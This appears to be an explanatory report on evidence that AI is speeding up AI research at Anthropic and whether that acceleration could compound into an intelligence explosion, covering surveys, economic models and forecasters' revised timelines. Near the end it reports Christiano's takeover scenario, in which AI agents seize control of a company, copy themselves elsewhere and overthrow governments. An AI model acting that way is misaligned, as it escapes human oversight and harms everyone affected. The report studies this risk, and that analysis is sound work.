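That slowdown has ended. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says that more recent models speed developers up materially, but METR can no longer measure the effect well with the same kind of trial. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the trial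 likely understates the benefit. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

The trial's finding about self-assessment is still relevant, though it doesn't show that people always overestimate. In a survey METR published in May (METR, 2026), respondents' median estimate was that their speed had increased threefold, but that the value of their work had increased only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

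In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people at length. That November, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at the company reported that it had multiplied their productivity by a median of two and an average of more than three. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing around four times as much as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

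The March question excludes extra projects that people took on only because AI made them easy. Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, since many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. METR has also warned that such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the public could not tell what the fourfold figure meant. A team might produce four times as much because each person works four times faster or supervises several pieces of work at once. These aren't equivalent, because some research steps have to happen in order and working in parallel cannot shorten them. The post gave a low-confidence guess that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times faster overall and about 1.75 times faster at research engineering.

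By autumn, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a roughly twelvefold uplift. These reports are much weaker evidence than the March poll. A twelvefold uplift would mean that almost every part of the job had sped up. By Amdahl's law, if tasks that made up a tenth of the original working time have not sped up, the whole job can be at most ten times faster.

### How agents do at research on their own

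Claude performs best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result does not mean that the company can train its real models 52 times faster.

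In an experiment Anthropic published in April, agents also did well on a more open-ended problem, finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

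Kirgis and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who judged the results, rejected both pieces of research. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a digest of AI research, calls the method a "shadow evaluation" and traces it to CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. Kirgis and colleagues also recorded their predictions beforehand, which made it harder to claim afterwards that they had expected the outcome.

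Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a study they ran. But the failures resemble what Anthropic has found about Claude's judgement. For its June essay, the company selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

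### How this fits with a doubled pace

Agents that cannot replace researchers can still make them much faster. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, running and analysing experiments takes 30 per cent, and choosing directions and judging results takes 20 per cent. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and the experimental work four times faster but doesn't help with the rest, the job takes 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.2 = 0.325 of the original time, so the researcher works about 3.1 times as fast.

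Kwa cites a rough equation for the pace of research, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt. By that equation, an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace without any extra research compute. Researchers would therefore be close to doubling the pace even without AI's help in choosing what to work on.

Anthropic's essay similarly argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, faster execution can speed up progress a great deal, even if agents still do poorly at open-ended research on their own. As Lorica notes, METR's estimate also mainly concerns well-defined tasks, so agents could be improving much more slowly at open-ended research.

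The higher self-reports are harder to reconcile with the measured pace. With research compute fixed, a twelvefold uplift would make progress about 3.9 times faster (12^0.55), well above METR's estimate. The fourfold uplift that staff reported in March would make it 2.1 times faster, but Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. Delay could explain some of the difference, because faster research takes time to produce a better model. A shortage of compute could also limit progress more than this equation allows. But given the evidence from METR's studies, exaggerated self-reports are probably part of the explanation.

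Agents also save less time because they are unreliable at open-ended work, so a person has to check their work before anyone relies on it. In the example above, choosing directions and judging results took a fifth of the original working time. If people have to keep doing that work at the old speed, labour uplift cannot exceed a factor of five, however fast AI makes everything else.

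## Whether the acceleration would feed on itself

AI could speed up Anthropic's research once, to a steady faster pace, or each better model could speed up the work on the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the second possibility in 1965. He reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later developed the idea. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites critics such as François Chollet, who expect diminishing returns or other constraints to prevent such an explosion.

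Good was too confident. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could slow down even if machines did all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines improved. They prefer to ask whether AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that better AI would make AI improve faster even if nobody added researchers or chips.

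In her post of 6 November, Cotra calculates that AI must already be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She also warns that the acceleration could compound to superintelligence (AI far beyond people in virtually every field) within a year. Getting from METR's estimate that the pace has doubled to the tenfold figure takes only a few steps of arithmetic, but the warning depends on several further assumptions.

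### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of those two factors add. In Anthropic's example, both factors triple in a normal year, so each contributes half of the growth.

METR found that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so software has to supply all the extra growth. Suppose that compute and software each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the total doubles from two to four and compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, or three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two units out of three, doubling the total to six means software has to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses this range of about 2.5 to 3 times.

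The range is reasonable, though perhaps slightly low. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency three- to tenfold, depending on which stages of development the estimate covers. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for 42 to 60 per cent of the growth, and software progress has to speed up by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4.

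METR measured points on Epoch AI's index, not effective compute, but this makes little difference. Scores on the index have risen by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, across many orders of magnitude, so gaining points twice as fast means roughly that effective compute doubles twice as often.

Cotra then works out how much extra labour this takes. She treats labour and experiment compute as equally important and assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas production function. If experiment compute stays on its old path, four times the labour only doubles software progress, because the square root of 4 is 2. The labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in software:

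| Software's share of earlier growth | Speed-up in software needed to double the total | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Since METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up, Cotra widens the range for software to between 2 and 3, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, would lower this to between 3.5 and 7.4. By his equation, an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double software progress, but by Cotra's first step it would not double the growth of effective compute. Extra computers would reduce the required uplift by more than Greenblatt's exponents do. If Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, as Tadepalli thinks it had reason to do, every figure in the last column would halve.

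Cotra also accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster use up the easy improvements faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and experiment compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Hiring has not sped up much, so AI has to contribute more and more labour just to maintain the new pace.

Suppose, for example, that software efficiency normally triples in a year, and that each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep improving at the same rate. After six months at twice the old speed, efficiency is about 1.7 times higher than it would otherwise have been. Staying at double speed then takes 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5, times the old research effort, which requires a labour uplift of 12 instead of 4. At 2.5 times the old speed, the required uplift would rise from about 6 to 32 over the same six months.

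Cotra estimates "maybe" tenfold and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. As the example shows, the figure depends heavily on how long AI has been speeding up the work, which is unclear from METR's public evidence. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold. Her calculation makes that number less implausible than it first appears, because scarce experiment compute and harder problems offset much of a large uplift. But her range is so wide that many different self-reports would be consistent with it.

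A tenfold uplift would change much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because extra people cannot shorten steps that have to happen in order. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) quotes her as saying that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring "every qualified human in the world".

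### The condition for compounding

A large uplift will keep growing only if the extra research that better AI makes possible outpaces the rising difficulty of the research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this race with a standard model from the economics of innovation. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) how quickly progress gets harder as efficiency rises.

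Once AI does all the research, research effort (E) grows in proportion to software efficiency (A), because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, which is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort. If r is above 1, the extra effort is more than enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so that doubling arrives sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the extra effort is not enough, and the next doubling takes longer.

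Chan and colleagues work through a case above the line, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. The growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software improvements in training. If λ were half as large, at 0.70, and everything else stayed the same, the case would fall below the line and each doubling would take 24 per cent longer than the last.

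| Doubling of software efficiency | Months it takes if r is about 1.4 | Months it takes if r is about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 25.1 |
| All nine together | About 17 | About 111 |

Software becomes 512 times as efficient in both cases. In the first, this takes less than a year and a half, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now. In the second, it takes more than nine years.

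If the first case continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. That cannot happen, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware speed is limited, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The model can show whether progress would accelerate at first, but not where it would stop.

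### How close AI research is to the line

Those calculations assume that AI already does all the research. While people still do much of it, better software adds less research effort because it speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much research effort better software would have to add for the acceleration to sustain itself.

They assumed that r is about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year. For the acceleration to feed on itself, each doubling of software efficiency therefore has to double research effort. Each doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

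Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. In March, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had multiplied their own output fourfold. Even if AI had multiplied research effort by that much between the two models, each point would correspond to an increase of only about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues considered the fourfold figure very likely too high and concluded that the acceleration was not yet sustaining itself.

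Cotra's tenfold uplift would not change that verdict on its own. Suppose that AI supplied all of it within a single year, while Anthropic's index was rising at about 29 points a year. With labour counting for half, research effort grew by the square root of 10, or about 3.2-fold. That is only about 4 per cent a point, far below the 15 per cent, though scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. Lifland and colleagues infer that each point has recently been adding more than the one before, so the latest models may be adding effort faster than this average.

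The line may be lower than 15 per cent. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs have still been tripling, r is about 2.1, and each point has to add only about 7 per cent. Growth in software efficiency is uncertain enough that AI research could be on either side of the line.

Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so it is not an independent finding.

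Progress can speed up even if the acceleration isn't self-sustaining, because AI companies also keep adding staff and chips. METR's doubling is evidence that AI has made Anthropic's research faster, but not that research would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

### How quickly ideas run out

In fields from agriculture to drug development, researchers have needed more and more effort to maintain the same rate of progress. This is also true of AI research, but its software has improved unusually fast for the effort invested. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of researchers and found that software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1.

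Chan and colleagues use estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three extend below 1, so the data favour acceleration but don't rule out the opposite. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields and could bias the result in either direction.

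A more serious difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they studied. Some software improvements, such as the Transformer, give large gains only when training compute is high. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining software improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may therefore have depended on bigger computers, and r would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

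They illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling software efficiency alone leaves it at 10,000, but doubling both raises it to 40,000. Real progress is unlikely to depend on scale so completely, but any dependence of this kind makes an explosion from software alone harder.

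Other omissions bias estimates of r in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and better tools for agents. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers. One brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could, so a more capable model could contribute more than these estimates assume. Nobody has measured any of these biases well enough to add them up. The historical record is also a weak guide to an explosion because researchers have tested this kind of model mainly on fields that grew by a few per cent a year.

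### Experiments and the chips to run them

The most serious objection to compounding is that AI research also needs compute for experiments. Cotra's production function gives labour and compute equal weight, the same assumption that makes today's labour uplift so impressive. If the λ of 1.40 describes labour and compute growing together, as they did historically, then adding labour with the same number of chips has only half the effect. In that case λ is 0.70, as in the right-hand column of the table, and progress slows down.

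The slowdown follows only if better software leaves the number of useful experiments unchanged. If researchers can learn what they need from trial models of a fixed ability, doubling software efficiency lets them train twice as many on the same chips. Labour and experiments then double together, and λ goes back up to 1.40. But if trial models have to improve along with the newest models, the efficiency gain goes into making both more capable, and researchers can't run any more experiments for each new model.

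Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace experiment compute. If researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them better, a shortage of chips matters little. But if every idea needs a large experiment, the supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company has. In their model, an intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They think this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

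They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips for each employee, so the strength of the response shows how easily chips can replace people. They measured this as an elasticity, as Kwa did for code and other work. Cotra's production function has an elasticity of exactly 1, and at an elasticity of 0 neither labour nor compute is any use without the other.

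Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted how many experiments close to the size of the newest model a company could afford. The results differ because computing became cheaper, but the newest models grew so much that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. The first estimate implies that limited compute for experiments would not prevent an explosion, while the second implies that it almost certainly would.

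The data cannot settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that outsiders knew little about research compute, the quantity that matters most here.

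AI might also loosen the constraint by making small experiments more informative. If a company can trust experiments on models a thousandth of the newest model's size instead of a hundredth, it can run ten times as many on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind would not sustain an explosion, but an advantage that kept growing as AI improved could.

Chips used to run AI researchers can't be used to run experiments at the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). An AI agent produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one working day. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times lower or higher. Experiments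 would then be very scarce relative to research labour. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models earn money that companies can spend on more chips. This second feedback loop could sustain acceleration even if software alone could not, but factories and power stations take much longer to build than software.

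Laboratories could test the question directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Training runs that take months

Better software speeds up research only once a company has built it into a model its researchers can use. Training runs for the newest models can take three months or more. In the faster case above, the third doubling of software efficiency takes only 2.6 months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, efficiency could double at most once every three months, about 1.5 times the starting pace.

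The limit is less strict in practice, because one run can include several improvements. Longer gaps between models would then mean a bigger improvement with each new model, but the AI systems doing the research would stay at the same level during each gap, so the feedback would be slower. Companies can also keep improving an existing model with further training and better tools, and more efficient training lets them reach a given ability in less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods could achieve.

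A company starting a long training run also has to decide which improvements to include, and waiting becomes more valuable as research gets faster. If the software will be twice as efficient in a month, starting today may be a mistake. A company under pressure would have strong reasons to choose shorter runs, so training time would probably slow an explosion rather than prevent it.

### Tasks that resist automation

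Amdahl's law applies to the feedback loop too, since any essential work that AI cannot do limits the speed of the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at and progress then slows until it can improve the rest. Some improvements are also limited in size. If the code that runs on a company's chips already uses half of their capacity, even perfect code would run only twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, as with code optimisation, and least with new model designs that only a large training run can test.

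Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, doubts that the skills AI still lacks matter much. AI had recently solved famous open problems in mathematics without showing that it could ask deep new questions or found new fields. He thinks the ability to solve problems is worth even more in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding as well as answers, whereas an AI laboratory mostly wants a recipe that improves its models and can manage without a theory of why it works. Many advances have also come from combining known ideas. Patel recounts an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

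In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects the same automation to have a smaller effect. He agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, but he thinks this will make experiments easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature. He expects good ideas to become the scarce resource as engineering gets easier.

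The two disagree about how much of AI progress comes from searching through options that a computer can score. Patel's comparison with mathematics is strongest for problems whose solutions can be tested quickly. It is weaker for research whose results appear only in a large, expensive model, where chips are also scarcest. Anthropic's figures suggest that automation is still spreading quickly. By August, Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. Those tasks were presumably the easiest to hand over, so the figure is weak evidence of how hard the last ones will be to automate.

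An explosion could also happen even if people keep doing some tasks for a while. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which acceleration continues despite such bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That work covers automated research on hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports an explosion from software alone.

### Superintelligence within a year

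In her "naive extrapolation", Cotra assumes that the present speed-up will compound, and she states this condition in her subtitle, which begins "If acceleration compounds". Linch describes the compounding as a twofold speed-up, followed by a fourfold and then an eightfold one.

The amount of progress depends heavily on the time between those steps. If the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again every six months, the coming year will see three years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every three months, the year will see seven and a half. METR measured one doubling by comparing two averages over long periods, so its result does not show how soon another would follow.

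The starting speed also matters. Chan and colleagues start from the historical pace of software progress, and their nine doublings take about 17 months. If software is already improving 2.5 times as fast as that, as Cotra infers for Anthropic, the nine doublings take about seven months. An explosion within a year is therefore arithmetically possible with ordinary estimates of r. But this calculation combines Anthropic's present speed with a formula for fully automated research, and Anthropic has not fully automated its research. Davidson's simple model, which Lifland and colleagues describe, also gives superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain an explosion.

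The exact labour uplift matters little to this prediction. An explosion could be starting even if researchers were six times faster instead of ten, and a growth spurt could be near its end even if they were twenty times faster. The prediction depends much more on two assumptions: that AI will soon take over most of the remaining research tasks, and that it will raise research effort faster than problems get harder, without waiting for more chips. The evidence for the first is a rapid trend in automation that covers only a short period. The central estimates of r support the second, but they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and the only direct study of experiment compute gave opposite answers.

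Superintelligence also requires AI to improve at much more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think the first self-sustaining acceleration would more likely be narrow, concentrated in software, mathematics and other fields where computers can check the answers. Progress in other fields, such as biology, may depend on slow and expensive real-world experiments. A narrow system could still find methods that let AI learn other subjects from far less data, and the acceleration would then spread. Without such a discovery, Anthropic's models could rapidly get better at designing their successors while their progress in biology remained limited by the pace of laboratory experiments.

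## How forecasters and sceptics responded

METR's report led several prominent forecasters to bring forward their predictions of highly capable AI, in some cases by years. Sceptics replied that METR had measured the speed-up badly, that it would not lead to an explosion in AI progress, or that institutions would determine how quickly AI changed the world. Some of these people disagree less than they seem to, because they are forecasting different events.

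### What the forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. People who forecast "superintelligence" usually mean something like TED-AI or beyond.

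Someone can consistently expect a SAR in 2027 and think an AI takeover that year unlikely. A SAR could be superb at designing AI models and still be a poor lawyer or biologist. A takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, requires very capable AI that acts against people's wishes and that nobody manages to stop. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds another event, the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

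### Expectations before the report

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later.

At first, progress fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, an estimate the two raised to about 75 per cent in July. At the 65 per cent rate, the take-off that lasts a year in the scenario would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

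The group's forecasts then moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. Kokotajlo expected a SAR sooner than his co-authors did and gave it even odds of arriving before 2029.

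Hardly anyone had expected AI to be speeding up research as much as METR estimated. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The AI Futures Project's model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, gave a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

Forecasts of what models could do had also been too cautious. On 24 October, before METR's report, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The worst predictions came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath,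 a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that all of them now expected a SAR in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They calculated from it that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

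They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' "research taste", their judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
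| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. The labour uplift method could give dates that are too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

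The February date is the least convincing. The full model simulates many futures under different assumptions, and the group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. That treats METR's estimate as correct. But the model gave this result less than a 4 per cent chance, so the estimate may be wrong as well as the model, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor of 1.3. The remaining futures also tend to be those with the most aggressive assumptions, so they reach a SAR soon afterwards. When the group also required a factor of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

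Lifland and colleagues described their analysis of why the model had failed as highly preliminary. They had published it quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their overall forecast also relies on methods other than the filtered model, and most of these also point to 2027.

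### Christiano, Sentinel, Patel and Todd

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave three lectures on AI risk, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

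Patel (2026) interviewed Paul Christiano on 16 November in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He thought the risk of an AI takeover within the year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Constantin (2026) used the 10 per cent figure in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds a third figure, a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

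These numbers have different conditions, so they should not be combined. The one-in-three figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10 per cent figure includes the possibility that somebody does. It would therefore be a mistake to divide 10 per cent by one third and conclude that the chance of takeover is 30 per cent once superintelligence exists. Christiano said the takeover risk would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers went at full speed. The 50 per cent figure has no one-year limit.

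In the scenario Christiano fears, a company's AI agents gain control of the company during a rapid intelligence explosion and copy themselves elsewhere. They then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the government. He thinks companies would struggle to stop partway through, because their security is too weak to keep others from stealing the models or methods. He therefore wants them to pause work on better algorithms. He stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

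*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported other revisions, including one by the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, also came to expect superintelligence by 2030. For the previous year and a half he had argued that models were less useful at work than they looked because they could not learn as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that this limits their productivity, and calls it naive to think that a model such as GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He changed his mind because of the argument that AI research in particular rewards the kind of problem-solving at which models already excel. His date is at least two years later than the one the AI Futures Project emphasises.

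Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. A forecast like this depends on which curve is used. Suppose the share of work Claude led rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the seven months to August 2026. A straight line through those points reaches 95 per cent in about March 2028. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a new technology spreads, reaches it in about April 2027. Todd's date for near-full automation falls between the two, but neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate.

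Mowshowitz thought most of these people had changed their minds too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their research, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He made only minor changes to his own forecast and worried that some people were now overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

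### Doubts about the size of the speed-up

One of the better objections draws on the economist's question of what people would give up to keep a tool. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he became less comfortable with them on reflection. He had shown that a sevenfold labour uplift would be enough for AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. He then asked what a sevenfold uplift would imply about Anthropic's choices.

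Tadepalli models software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making researchers seven times faster would multiply progress by about 2.9, and losing 91 per cent of research compute would divide it by about the same amount. If AI models really made a company's researchers seven times faster, the company should therefore prefer losing 91 per cent of its research compute to losing the models. It should also prefer dismissing 98 per cent of its researchers, since having 50 times as many people does not make research 50 times faster. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

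OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its people, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

This is useful evidence, but OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with older AI that already helped them, while a total labour uplift compares new AI with no AI. The survey also covered a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much. His comparison casts more doubt on the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October through emoji reactions in informal Slack polls. He suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since few people would describe themselves as 1,100 per cent more productive.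 He had been tempted to give a large answer himself after AI helped him write a review in eight hours that would otherwise have taken a working week, but his usual tasks had not sped up fivefold.

Tadepalli also repeats his argument that Anthropic probably expanded its research compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling research compute relative to the old trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

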